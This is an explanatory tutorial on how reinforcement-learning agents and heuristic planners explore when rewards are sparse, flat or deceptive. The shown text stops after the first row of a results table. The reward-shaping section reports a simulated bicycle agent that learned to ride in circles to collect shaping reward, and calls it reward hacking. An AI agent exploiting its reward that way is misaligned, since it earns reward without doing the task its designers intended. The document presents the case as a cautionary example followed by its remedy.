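# How AI agents explore when rewards are sparse or flat

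## Recognising a sparse, flat or deceptive reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (a game, a simulated robot, a web browser) and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can. Standard algorithms make actions more likely when more reward followed them, so they only start to work once the agent has encountered some difference in reward. If rewards are rare, equal everywhere or misleading, the agent has to search first, and the suitable search method depends on which of these conditions holds.

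### One maze, three rewards

A small maze with two rows of six cells can illustrate sparse, flat and deceptive rewards. The agent starts in the third cell of the bottom row, and the exit is the sixth cell of the same row, three cells to the east. But a wall separates the fifth and sixth cells, and the two rows connect only at their ends. The agent must therefore go two cells west, one north, five east and one south, nine moves in all.

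The *state* is whatever about the present situation matters for what happens next, here the agent's cell. An *action* is a move north, south, east or west, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, $\pi(a|s)$. An *episode* is one attempt from the start (a *rollout* is the same thing seen as a record), and in this maze it ends at the exit or after 50 moves. The *return* is the sum of rewards over the episode,

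$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. It is 1 in the sums below.

The same maze can carry quite different rewards:

- **Sparse.** The agent gets +1 for entering the exit and 0 for every other move. A sparse reward is zero on almost every step and informative only on rare successes.
- **Flat.** The agent gets −1 for every move until it is out. Every failed episode scores −50, wherever the agent went, so no neighbouring choice looks better than another.
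- **Deceptive.** After each move the agent gets minus its straight-line distance to the exit. Going east improves the reward for two moves and ends at the wall. Local improvements lead away from the best outcome.

In the deceptive case, reaching the exit is still the best policy. Standing at the wall for the rest of the episode returns −51, while the nine-move route returns about −26. If the limit were 20 moves instead of 50, standing at the wall would return −21 and be the better policy. The reward would then be wrong rather than deceptive, and more exploration would not fix it.

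*Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* (2022) used a maze of this type with both the distance reward (plus 10,000 points at the exit) and the −1 reward. It calls the −1 version "sparse", an example of how loosely the literature uses these terms. The categories also overlap, since the +1 reward is sparse but also flat in every cell except the one next to the exit.

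*Exploitation* means choosing the action that looks best on present knowledge. *Exploration* means trying something else in order to learn. *State coverage* is the share of reachable states that the agent has visited: an agent that exploits the distance reward visits three of the twelve cells, so its state coverage is 25%. (Planning papers also use "coverage" for the number of benchmark problems a planner solves within a budget, which is a different quantity.)

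### Why random play can fail in a small environment

Suppose a task has $N$ steps with two actions at each step, and exactly one sequence of actions earns the reward. A uniformly random policy gets each step right with probability 1/2 and the whole sequence with probability $2^{-N}$, so it needs $2^N$ episodes on average to find the reward. That is 1,024 episodes for $N = 10$ and 1,048,576 for $N = 20$. After 1,048,576 episodes of the 20-step task, about 37% of random agents would still not have found the reward.

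*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) turned this chain into a grid called Deep Sea. A diver starts in the top left corner of an $N \times N$ grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right. A chest lies in the bottom right corner, and she reaches it only by moving right at every step. Which of the two actions means "right" varies from cell to cell, so repeating one action does not work. The grid has $N^2$ cells, but she can reach only $N(N+1)/2$ of them from the fixed start (*Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, 2025). For $N = 20$, she can reach 210 of the 400 cells, and random play needs a million episodes to find the chest.

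In the maze, a uniformly random agent reaches the exit in about 8% of its 50-move episodes because it can undo a wrong move. In Deep Sea it can't, so a single left move puts the reward out of reach for the rest of the episode.

Deep Sea is also deceptive. Each move to the right gives a reward of $-0.01/N$, and a move to the left gives zero. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) lists this as a separate difficulty from the $2^{-N}$ chance of reaching the large reward by random moves. The two difficulties compound. A common default, ε-greedy, usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but takes a random one with a small probability ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the agent has learned the small penalty at the first ten cells of the diagonal. It then moves right at each cell with probability 0.05 and gets past all ten about once in ten trillion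 episodes, compared with once in 1,024 for a uniformly random agent.

The task itself is not hard. In the 2017 analysis, an agent that assumes the chest holds treasure until it has looked learns the best policy within $N$ episodes, or 20 for $N = 20$. Neural networks need more episodes, but far fewer than a million. For $N = 20$, the method in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) first reached the goal after about 400 episodes and settled on the best policy by about 600.

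### Why a learner without a reward learns nothing

An agent that plays 10,000 random episodes of the 20-step chain, where all rewards but the last are zero, has a 99% chance of never seeing a nonzero reward. In that case, every action it tried has led to the same total reward of zero, so the rewards give it no reason to prefer one action over another.

One family of algorithms keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows action $a$ in state $s$, and after each step applies

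$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ the step size. If the estimates start at zero and every $r$ is zero, the bracket is zero and nothing changes. Policy-gradient algorithms, the other large family, adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to $G\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$. With $G = 0$ the adjustment is zero too. Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi (2023), in *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the situation as the maximisation of a flat function: there is no slope to follow, and the usual small random perturbations amount to choosing all actions evenly. The agent then goes on acting at random, which is how it failed to find the reward in the first place.

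The −1 reward is a partial exception. A policy-gradient learner that subtracts the average return, as most do, still gets a signal of $-50 - (-50) = 0$. But a learner whose $Q$ estimates start at zero will explore, because the estimate for each action it tries drops below zero, which makes untried actions look better. It does this without learning anything about where the exit is. With rewards of 0 and +1 this effect disappears, as *Context-Dependent Upper-Confidence Bounds for Directed Exploration* (2018) points out for a sparse version of Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill.

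The same lack of signal also occurs in language-model training when every rollout in a group fails, and in planning when a heuristic (an estimate of how far a state is from the goal) is constant over a region.

### Three settings

How much all this matters depends on what the agent can do with its environment.

With a *known model*, the agent has the rules for transitions and rewards and can query them in any order, so it doesn't have to find the chest by chance. In Deep Sea with $N = 20$, it can plan by working backwards from the bottom row, which takes 420 evaluations, one for each of two actions in 210 states. Planning becomes hard again when there are too many states to enumerate.

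With a *resettable simulator*, the agent can start from a state of its choice and sample what follows. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that learning no longer requires exploration if the agent can choose any state and action. But the agent then has to know which states exist. In *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*, Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a video game, where the agent would need to know which images are valid frames. They therefore allow resets only to states the agent has already visited, which is easy to do with saved checkpoints. Many of their learning agents solved Deep Sea with these resets but got zero reward when they could restart only from the top.

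In *one continuous run*, the agent carries on from wherever it is. A diver who has only one dive and doesn't know what the actions do has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared agents trained in a single long lifetime with agents trained in episodes. On a salad-making task, the lifelong agents solved 0% of the evaluation tasks and the episodic agents solved 12%. The lifelong agents often got stuck in corners or in areas without resources. Some environments also contain states from which the agent cannot return to the task, which *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) studies.

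Most reinforcement learning sits between the last two settings: the agent returns to the start after each episode, and cannot return to anywhere else.

### Which features make a sparse task hard

Reward density can be a misleading guide to a task's difficulty. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) define it as the share of transitions with a reward above the usual base value, and call a reward sparse when that share is far below 1. In the maze, only one transition in 44 is rewarded, yet random play gets out in about 13 episodes. They found a similar mismatch in a small environment with 101 transitions, three of them rewarded. When they removed up to four unrewarded transitions, density rose from 3/101 to at most 3/97, but a random agent reached the exit less often. Because they chose which transitions to remove, this shows that density can mislead but not how often it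 does. In a second experiment, they rewarded cooperating agents for crossing laser beams on the way to an exit, and varied the delay before the reward. Density stayed the same, but the agents learned better policies when the delay was shorter.

Catacora Ocana and colleagues instead call a domain sparse if a uniformly random policy has almost no chance of getting a reward. Their overview lists nine features that change how hard such a domain is.

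| Feature | Meaning | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Resettability | The designer can choose the starting state | Helps: training can begin near the goal |
| Reversibility | The agent can always return to an earlier state | Helps: it can learn backwards from the goal |
| Retracing steps | The agent must revisit states, e.g. fetch a key and return | Visited states look exhausted |
| Partially ordered subtasks | Several skills, with no signal when one is complete | The agent masters one and forgets others |
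| Distractors | Moving things irrelevant to the task | They attract curiosity |
| Stochastic dynamics | The same action can have different outcomes | Prediction errors stay high everywhere |
| Action-prediction degeneracy | Different actions have the same outcome | Disturbs methods that infer actions |
| Deadly states | Some states end the episode early | The agent stops short of the danger |
| Procedural generation | Each episode has a new layout | Every state looks new |

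Catacora Ocana and colleagues regard retracing steps, distractors and procedural generation as the most fundamental challenges, but their experiment concerns stochastic dynamics. They put an agent with a curiosity bonus (extra reward for transitions it predicts badly) into a maze of 35 sectors with a single reward at the far end. The agent learned to reach the reward in nearly every episode. When they made the environment repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, the agent never found the reward in 40 million frames and visited five sectors on average, a state coverage of 14%. They ran each condition only three times, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

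Most of the evidence for the seven harmful features comes from agents with bonuses like this one, so the table is best read as a list of cases where those methods fail. A distractor poses little risk to a planner with a known model.

### A diagnostic procedure

Since the reward function alone settles so little, the practical course is to measure.

1. **Run a uniformly random policy** for $n$ episodes at the intended episode length, and count the successes $k$. The estimate of the success rate is $p = k/n$. If $k$ is zero, $p$ is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence and could be far smaller. Record state coverage as well, since a random agent that never leaves the first room has a different problem from one that goes everywhere and misses the goal.

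2. **Compare $1/p$ with the budget.** The maze needs about 13 episodes and Deep Sea with $N = 20$ about 1.05 million. This is the average wait for one success, and a learner usually needs several, so a budget of only $1/p$ is too small. If the budget is many times larger, random exploration will probably do.

3. **Check how often scores differ between neighbouring choices.** From a sample of states, try each action and compare the rewards, or compare the returns of short rollouts. In the maze, the −1 reward never differs between actions, and the +1 reward differs in one of the eleven cells before the exit. The distance reward differs in all eleven. Ties nearly everywhere mean a flat reward.

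4. **Check whether the best-scoring direction leads to the goal.** Follow the best-scoring action from the start until nothing improves. In the maze with the distance reward this ends after two moves, one cell from the exit in a straight line and eleven moves away on foot. In a larger task, take a known solution and see whether the score falls along it. If nobody has a solution, a smaller version of the task may supply one: random play solves Deep Sea with $N = 4$ in 16 episodes on average, and the solution shows a cost at every step before the treasure.

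A task can fail more than one of these checks. Deep Sea with $N = 20$ fails the second and fourth but passes the third, because the small penalty for moving right gives the two actions different rewards. Even when scores differ often, the fourth check is therefore still needed to find out where those differences lead the agent.

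## Greedy search guided by a heuristic

When neighbouring choices differ in score, an agent can follow the better ones. This works well if the scores mostly lead towards the goal, but can fail badly otherwise. Planning is a good setting for studying this, because a planner is given the effects of every action and researchers can count exactly how many states it examines. A planner starts from an initial state and searches for a *plan*, a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A heuristic $h(s)$ guides the search. Here it estimates the number of actions needed to get from state $s$ to the goal, so lower values are better.

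### Best-first search and enforced hill-climbing

Plain hill-climbing repeatedly moves to a successor with a lower $h$. It needs almost no memory, but it stops permanently at the first state without such a successor. According to *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026), most planners that accept any plan, however long, use *greedy best-first search* instead. This algorithm keeps an *open list* of states it has generated but not yet examined, and a *closed list* of states it has examined.

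1. Put the initial state on the open list.
2. Move the state with the lowest $h$ from the open list to the closed list. This step *expands* the state.
3. Generate its successors. Discard those already on either list, stop if one of them is the goal, and add the rest to the open list.
4. Return to step 2. If the open list is empty, the problem has no solution.

*Enforced hill-climbing*, the main algorithm of the planner FF, combines hill-climbing with bursts of exhaustive search.

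1. From the current state $s$, run a breadth-first search, which expands states in order of their distance from $s$. Stop when it generates the goal or a state with an $h$ below $h(s)$.
2. Add the path to the plan, throw away both lists, and repeat from the new state.
3. If the breadth-first search runs out of states, give up.

### A U-shaped wall

An agent searches a seven-by-seven grid with a wall shaped like a U on its side. The agent starts in the mouth of the U, and the goal lies behind the closed end. The heuristic $h$ is the number of moves the agent would need to reach the goal if there were no wall. The left-hand grid below gives $h$ for each cell, with `#` for the wall. The start is the 5 in the middle row and the goal is the 0.

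```
 heuristic h               order of expansion

 9  8  7  6  5  4  3       15 16 17 18 19 20 21
 8  #  #  #  #  3  2       13  #  #  #  #  . 22
 7  6  5  4  #  2  1       11  8  6  4  #  . 23
 6  5  4  3  #  1  0       10  1  2  3  #  .  G
 7  6  5  4  #  2  1       12  9  7  5  #  .  .
 8  #  #  #  #  3  2       14  #  #  #  #  .  .
 9  8  7  6  5  4  3        .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

The right-hand grid shows the order in which best-first search expands the cells. The search generates successors in the order north, east, south, west, and breaks ties for the lowest $h$ by expanding the cell that was added to the open list first.

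The search needs 23 expansions to reach the goal, compared with five if the wall weren't there. The first three go straight to the closed end, where $h$ is 3. The search then expands the rest of the pocket's nine cells before any cell outside. It doesn't generate a cell with an $h$ below 3 until the 21st expansion. The shortest route has 13 moves, so perfect estimates would have saved ten expansions. This loss is small, but it grows with the area of the pocket. If the pocket were ten times as wide and deep, the search would expand all 900 of its cells before any cell outside.

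Enforced hill-climbing does worse here. It commits to two moves that lead to the closed end of the pocket. The breadth-first search from there spreads around both sides of the wall and expands 27 states before it finds one with a lower $h$. In total the algorithm expands 31 states, and its plan has 17 moves because the agent walks into the pocket and back out.

Platnick, Tomasz and colleagues (2025) define the parts of such a trap in *Breadth-First Search vs. Restarting Random Walks for Escaping Uninformed Heuristic Regions*. The *uninformative region* around a state $s$ is the set of states reachable from $s$ along paths on which every state $s'$ has $h(s') \geq h(s)$. An *exit* is a state in the region with at least one successor whose $h$ is below $h(s)$, and any such successor is an *escape state*. The *exit distance* is the length of the shortest path from $s$ to an exit. In the grid,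 the region around the closed end contains 30 of the 38 free cells. It has four exits and four escape states, and its exit distance is 12.

### Plateaus and tie-breaking

A *plateau* is a region in which every state has the same $h$. Open-list states from the plateau tie, so the tie-breaking rule determines which one is expanded next. Under a first-in-first-out rule, it is the state that has waited longest. States fewer moves away joined the list earlier, so the search expands states in order of distance, which is breadth-first search. Helmert (2006) points this out for his own planner in *The Fast Downward Planning System*. If $h$ were 5 everywhere in the grid, best-first search would expand 35 of the 37 free cells other than the goal.

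Breadth-first search takes a lot of computation in larger problems. With ten successors per state and an exit distance of five, it may have to generate around a million states, because the first escape state is six moves away.

A last-in-first-out rule would follow one branch to its end before trying another, which is sometimes much better and sometimes much worse. Fukunaga (2026), in *Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau*, built a small grid where first-in-first-out leads to 10 expansions and last-in-first-out to 27. Flipping the grid along its diagonal reverses the numbers. His analysis concerns A\*, which orders states by $h$ plus the cost so far, but the same reasoning applies to greedy search because the rule decides which of two equally rated corridors the search enters first. The order in which a planner lists its actions also matters. When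 Valenzano, Sturtevant and colleagues (2014), in *A Comparison of Knowledge-Based GBFS Enhancements and Knowledge-Free Exploration*, reversed that order in Fast Downward, the number of problems solved rose from 528 to 543 out of 790.

### Why unrecognised dead ends are worse

A plateau costs enforced hill-climbing time, but it can't defeat the algorithm by itself. If the goal is reachable from the current state, the breadth-first search will at worst find the goal, where $h$ is 0. *The FF Planning System* (2001) uses this argument to prove that enforced hill-climbing solves every problem without *dead ends*, which are states from which no plan reaches the goal. (Deciding whether a problem has any dead ends is in general as hard as planning itself.)

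Dead ends are also harmless if $h$ is infinite there, since the search can skip them. An *unrecognised* dead end is dangerous because $h$ is finite there and may make the state look promising. Enforced hill-climbing discards its alternatives each time $h$ improves, so after one step into such a state it cannot return.

Nomystery, a benchmark in which trucks deliver packages and cannot refuel, has many unrecognised dead ends. The FF heuristic solves a simplified problem, in which actions make facts true but never make them false, and counts the actions in that solution. Driving never uses up fuel in the simplified problem, so a state in which a truck has wasted its fuel still gets a low estimate.

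Platnick and colleagues tested enforced hill-climbing on 17 domains (families of problems) with known structure. On the easier of their two benchmark sets, it solved all 180 problems from domains where exits are always close. It solved an average of 219.6 of 240 problems from domains where the exit distance can grow with problem size, and 41.6 of 90 from domains with unrecognised dead ends. The last figure is rough because it comes from only three domains, but it fits the theory.

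When enforced hill-climbing fails, FF starts again from the initial state with greedy best-first search. Its developers first tried restarting the hill-climbing with random variations, but every attempt ran into the same problems. Best-first search can recover from a dead end because the alternatives are still on its open list. However, it may take a very long time to reach them, because it first expands every state beyond the mistake that has a lower $h$ than they do.

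### Repairs

Search on a plateau is slow largely because states have many successors. *Preferred operators* are actions that the heuristic's calculation marks as promising. Suppose a robot in room A holds two balls that belong in room B. It can move to room B or drop either ball, but the solution to the simplified problem starts with the move, so FF considers only that action. This pruning can remove every solution, so FF turns it off in its best-first search. Fast Downward uses a safer version, which keeps a second open list for states reached by preferred operators and alternates between the two lists. Because the second list is much shorter, the search gets deep into the plateau sooner.

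Valenzano and colleagues tested whether the advice matters or whether any second list would work as well. With the FF heuristic and random action order, Fast Downward solved 526.9 problems without a second list and 606.8 with preferred operators. When they filled the second list with randomly chosen successors, it solved 554.1, so about a third of the gain came without any advice.

Breadth-first search also ignores differences in $h$ between states in an uninformative region. Coles and Smith (2007), in *Marvin*, replaced the breadth-first part of enforced hill-climbing with *least-bad-first search*, a best-first search that always expands the unexpanded state with the lowest $h$. From the closed end of the U, this takes 21 expansions instead of 27, because the search doesn't follow the southern corridor once $h$ starts to fall in the northern one. On a perfectly flat plateau, all states have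 the same $h$, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

Coles and Smith also argue that the nearest exit, which breadth-first search finds, can be further from the goal than other exits, and their planner sometimes found shorter plans than FF. Platnick and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the nearest exit may still be preferable because a short path uses less fuel or other resources and so may be less likely to end in a dead end.

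Both repairs still rely on the heuristic. If it is wrong, a planner may do better to ignore it occasionally. In *epsilon-greedy* best-first search, the planner expands a random state from the open list with probability ε, and otherwise expands the one with the lowest $h$. With ε = 0.2, Valenzano and colleagues' planner solved 585.1 of the 790 problems on average, compared with 528 without randomness. The exact value mattered little, since every ε they tried from 0.05 to 0.5 gave at least 574. They also tried using random integers as a second heuristic. With random action order, this raised the number of problems solved from 526.9 to 586.0, about as much as a real second heuristic did (587.4).

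But choosing randomly from the open list helps little once useless states make up most of it. Xie, Müller and colleagues (2014), in *Type-Based Exploration with Multiple Search Queues for Satisficing Planning*, looked at an open list of 50,000 states in a Nomystery problem. Over 99% of the states had a lower $h$ than the only one that the eventual solution went through, and a uniformly random pick would nearly always miss that state.

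*Type-based* search groups states by their heuristic value $h$ and by the number of actions from the start. At every second expansion, it picks a group at random and then a state within that group, so a group of ten states is as likely to be picked as a group of ten thousand. With the FF heuristic, plain best-first search solved 1,561 of 2,112 competition problems and type-based search solved 1,755.6. On the 20 Nomystery problems, a typical run solved 9 with plain search, 11 with epsilon-greedy search (ε = 0.5) and 17 with type-based search.

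Type-based exploration helps less in a planner that already has other repairs. LAMA, a strong planner built on Fast Downward, already uses two heuristics and preferred operators. Adding type-based exploration raised the number of problems it solved from 1,913 to 1,949.8.

None of these methods directly uses what a state contains. Planners describe a state as a set of facts, such as the positions of the trucks, and two states with the same $h$ can differ in many of their facts. *Best-First Width Search* (Lipovetzky and Geffner, 2017) introduced a method of the same name that gives priority to states containing something new. To measure this, the planner looks for the smallest combination of facts that occurs in the state $s$ but did not occur in any earlier state. The number of facts in that combination is the state's *novelty*, $w(s)$. A cell in the grid has two facts, its column and its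 row. The cell east of the start has novelty 1 because no earlier cell was in that column. The cell north of that one has novelty 2 because earlier cells were in its column and in its row, but none was in both.

In the full algorithm, the planner measures novelty only against earlier states with the same heuristic value $h$. It expands the most novel states first and uses $h$ to break ties. On 280 problems from the 2014 planning competition, best-first search with the FF heuristic solved 55 and best-first width search solved 104. A version that used novelty only to escape plateaus solved 88.

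The order of the two criteria matters. If $h$ comes first and novelty breaks ties, a plateau can contain at most one state of novelty 1 for each fact in the problem, and once the planner has expanded those states, it returns to breadth-first order. If novelty comes first, the planner also expands novel states whose $h$ is not the lowest, so it can leave the plateau before expanding every state on it.

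*Consolidating LAMA with Best-First Width Search* (Corrêa and Seipp, 2024) found that combining two planners can solve fewer problems than either planner alone. Of 2,426 problems, with five minutes for each, LAMA solved 2,081 and the strongest version of best-first width search solved 2,042. LAMA with width search's full novelty list added solved 2,029. Corrêa and Seipp then simplified the novelty list and removed one of LAMA's own lists, and the resulting planner solved 2,120. In one set of 20 problems where an agent must visit every cell of a large grid, the new planner solved only 4, while LAMA solved all 20, because the new planner's record of seen facts often filled the memory.

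### Reward shaping

A learning agent doesn't usually have an open list to choose from, but its designer can still give it a heuristic by rewarding progress. *Reward shaping* adds an extra reward $F$ to the task's reward, so the agent gets a signal long before its first success. This is especially helpful when rewards are sparse, but it can also change what the agent learns to do.

The standard example is the simulated bicycle in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start, an early case of reward hacking.

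Suppose the goal is 100 metres away and the agent gets one point for each metre it moves closer, with no penalty for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 100 points in total. Riding in a circle ten metres across earns about ten points per lap, all on the half that heads toward the goal. After eleven laps, the agent has earned more than it would have by riding to the goal, and it can keep circling for more.

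Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that is higher for better states, and pays the agent the change in potential:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

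because every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs. If $\Phi$ is zero wherever an episode can end, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$. In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded, and the sum is the same.

So the total depends only on where the agent starts. By the same argument, shaping changes the return of every action in any later state $s$ by the same amount, $-\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that for any shaping reward without this form, there is some environment in which the best policy under the shaped reward is not the best one for the original task.

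For the bicycle, let $\Phi$ be minus the distance to the goal. With $\gamma = 1$, the agent gains ten points on one half of the circle and loses ten on the other, so the points from a full lap sum to zero. With $\gamma$ below 1, a single lap doesn't quite cancel, but the discounted total of the shaping reward doesn't depend on the route. It is 100 points whether the agent circles forever or reaches the goal. The only difference is that the agent that reaches the goal also gets the original reward for arriving.

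The guarantee can fail when a time limit ends the episode in a state where $\Phi$ is not zero, because the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains and depends on the agent's final state. The designer can fix this by treating the potential as zero after the final step. The extra rewards then add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ again, wherever the episode ended.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning, which depends on the potential just as the planner's speed depends on $h$. In the two-row maze with the wall in front of the exit, with $\gamma = 1$, the agent gets +1 for each of the nine correct moves if $\Phi$ is minus the number of moves left on the correct route. If $\Phi$ is minus the straight-line distance, the agent gets +2 for walking up to the wall, while the first three moves of the correct route all have a negative shaping reward. The best policy is the same in both cases, but with the straight-line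 potential the agent has to try moves with a negative shaping reward to find it.

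## Exploring by random sampling

An agent without a good heuristic or shaping potential can draw its next action, target or value estimate from a probability distribution. How well random sampling explores depends mostly on what the agent randomises and how long it keeps each random choice.

### Restarting random walks

The crudest method randomises every move. To escape from a state $s$ in an uninformative region, a planner does the following:

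1. Choose a walk length $\ell$.
2. Starting from $s$, move to a random successor up to $\ell$ times. Stop if $h$ falls below $h(s)$.
3. If the walk ends without success, return to $s$ and start another.

The planner stores only the current walk, so it needs very little memory. But it has no record of where earlier walks went, so it may visit the same states many times.

If each walk has at most $\ell$ moves and succeeds with probability $p$, the planner needs $1/p$ walks on average, or at most $\ell/p$ moves. Longer walks are more likely to succeed, but each failed walk uses more moves.

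The best length for a random walk depends on whether later moves can undo earlier mistakes. In the two-row maze, where the exit is nine moves away, a nine-move random walk that never tries to move into a wall reaches the exit with probability 1/512. Restarting after every nine moves therefore takes 4,608 moves on average, while walking without restarts takes 117.

Now suppose the goal is three moves away, with two choices at each move, and any wrong choice leads into an endless region with no way back. For any walk limit $\ell$ of at least three moves, one walk in eight succeeds on average. Across all its walks, the planner makes an average of 24 moves to reach the goal with $\ell = 3$ and 213 with $\ell = 30$. With $\ell = 2$ it never succeeds.

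A planner rarely knows the best length in advance. As Platnick and colleagues explain, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman solved this problem in 1993 with a fixed sequence of lengths:

$$1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, \dots$$

Each extension of the sequence repeats everything so far and then adds the next power of two. The first 15 walks are eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets eight moves in total. The number of different lengths grows only logarithmically with the total number of moves, so a suitable length always gets a reasonable share of them.

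If the best fixed length takes $T^*$ moves on average, the Luby sequence takes at most a constant times $T^* \log T^*$. No policy that ignores what happens during the walks has a lower average than the best fixed length, so the Luby sequence is within a logarithmic factor of the best such policy. In the three-move example, the sequence takes about 91 moves on average. Planners often multiply every length by a constant to reach deep states sooner, and multiplying by three would reduce the average in this example to about 39.

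Platnick and colleagues tested both approaches inside enforced hill-climbing, replacing its breadth-first search with random walks. On 220 hard problems where the exit distance can grow with problem size, the planner solved 80.2 with walks of length 10 and 101.4 with walks of length 50. It solved 107.8 when the Luby sequence set the walk lengths, and multiplying those lengths by two or four made almost no difference.

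### Rapidly-exploring random trees

A random walk tends to stay near its start. LaValle (1998), in *Rapidly-Exploring Random Trees*, proposed a method that randomises the target instead of the move. He designed it for robots, whose states are points in a continuous space, such as the position and speed of a car or the joint angles of an arm. The planner can check whether a state collides with an obstacle, but it has no map of the free space. It builds a tree of reachable states:

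1. Make the initial state the first node.
2. Draw a random point from the whole space.
3. Find the node nearest to that point.
4. Take a short step from that node towards the point. If there is no collision, add the new state as a node.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a node lies in the goal region.

A node's *Voronoi region* contains all points closer to it than to any other node. The chance that the planner selects a node is therefore proportional to the size of its region. Nodes at the edge of the tree have the largest regions because no other nodes lie beyond them, so the tree usually grows into unexplored space.

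Suppose a rapidly-exploring random tree starts at one end of a 100-metre corridor, grows by at most one metre per step, and already has a node at every metre up to 10. A random point then lies beyond the last node 90% of the time, and each such point makes the tree longer. If the planner instead chose a random node and a random direction, it would extend the far end only about 5% of the time. The tree needs roughly 230 samples to get 90 metres down the corridor, while a random walk needs 8,100 steps on average.

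LaValle saw the same contrast in two dimensions. His trees quickly reached the corners of a square, while a tree grown from randomly chosen nodes stayed densely packed around the start. In experiments without obstacles, the paths in his trees were 1.3 to 2 times as long as the shortest possible.

The method is *probabilistically complete* under mild conditions, which means that if a solution exists, the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. *Probabilistic completeness of RRT for geometric and kinodynamic planning with forward propagation* (Kleinbort, Solovey and colleagues, 2018) proves this for problems where some solution path stays at least a distance $\delta$ from all obstacles. The probability of failure after $k$ samples is at most $ae^{-bk}$ for some positive constants $a$ and $b$.

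A planner cannot use the guarantee to work out how large $k$ must be or to detect that a problem has no solution. The guarantee also doesn't cover every version of the algorithm. Kunz and Stilman showed in 2014 that one early variant is not probabilistically complete.

The proof also helps explain why narrow passages are difficult. Kleinbort and colleagues place a chain of small balls along the solution path, each with radius $\delta/5$ if the steps and the goal region are large enough. Once the tree has a node in one ball, any sample in the next ball extends the tree into it. For a path of length 1 through a unit square with $\delta = 0.05$, the chain has 100 balls, and about one sample in 3,200 lands in the next one. The tree therefore needs at most 320,000 samples on average. If $\delta$ is ten times smaller, the chain has ten times as many balls, each with a hundredth of the area, and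 the bound rises to 320 million. In six dimensions, the same narrowing would multiply the bound by ten million.

These bounds are very pessimistic for open spaces, where many other samples also help. But *Passage-traversing optimal path planning with sampling-based algorithms* (2025) still describes narrow passages as a severe challenge. Most remedies place more samples inside the passages. One method is to find two nearby points that both collide with obstacles while the point halfway between them is free, which suggests a gap. In *An Improved Rapidly Exploring Random Tree Algorithm for Path Planning*, Noel and Chawla (2024) check the neighbourhood of a point for collisions and add points where they detect a channel.

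A poor distance measure can also slow the tree's growth. In the grid with the U-shaped wall, many points behind the closed end are closest to nodes inside the pocket, and steps from those nodes towards the points run into the wall. For a car, a parking space one metre to the side is close in a straight line but takes several manoeuvres to reach. LaValle points out that the ideal measure would be the length of the shortest possible path between two states, but computing it is as hard as the planning problem itself. So the method depends on its distance measure much as greedy search depends on its heuristic, although the random targets keep it from relying on a single direction.

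### Random actions in learning agents

To extend a tree from any node, a planner must be able to resume from that node. Most learning agents can't do this, so they usually explore by adding randomness to their actions. An ε-greedy agent, for example, takes a random action with probability ε at each step.

The random steps are independent, so they tend to cancel out. After 100 random steps left or right along a line, an agent is typically only about 10 steps from where it began. If it chose a direction at random and kept it for ten steps at a time, 100 steps would typically take it about 32 steps away.

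Cancellation is worse when the agent explores only occasionally, because its usual policy keeps moving it back. Suppose an agent with four actions and ε = 0.1 must go north for ten steps, but its value estimates favour another direction. The probability of ten random steps north in a row is $(0.1/4)^{10}$, or about one in ten quadrillion.

*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) changes ε-greedy only by having the agent repeat each random action for a random number of steps, $n$. The probability of drawing $n$ is proportional to $1/n^2$, so about 61% of the durations are a single step, but 6% are at least ten steps and 0.6% are more than 100. In the example above, the agent now begins a run of at least ten steps north about once in 600 decisions.

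The long tail of this distribution matters because the agent doesn't know how far away the reward is. If all durations were short, the agent would rarely get far. If they were spread evenly up to a very large maximum, it would spend nearly all its time exploring and hardly use what it had learned.

Dabney and colleagues first compared the two methods on four small tasks with sparse rewards, and holding actions led to faster learning on all four. They then tested holding actions on 57 Atari games with R2D2, a strong deep reinforcement learning agent, and measured the results after 30 billion frames of play. Scores in the table are relative to human play. The human gap is how far the agent falls short of humans on average, so lower is better.

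| Version of R2D2 | Median score | Mean score | Human gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.44 | 39.55 | 0.102 |
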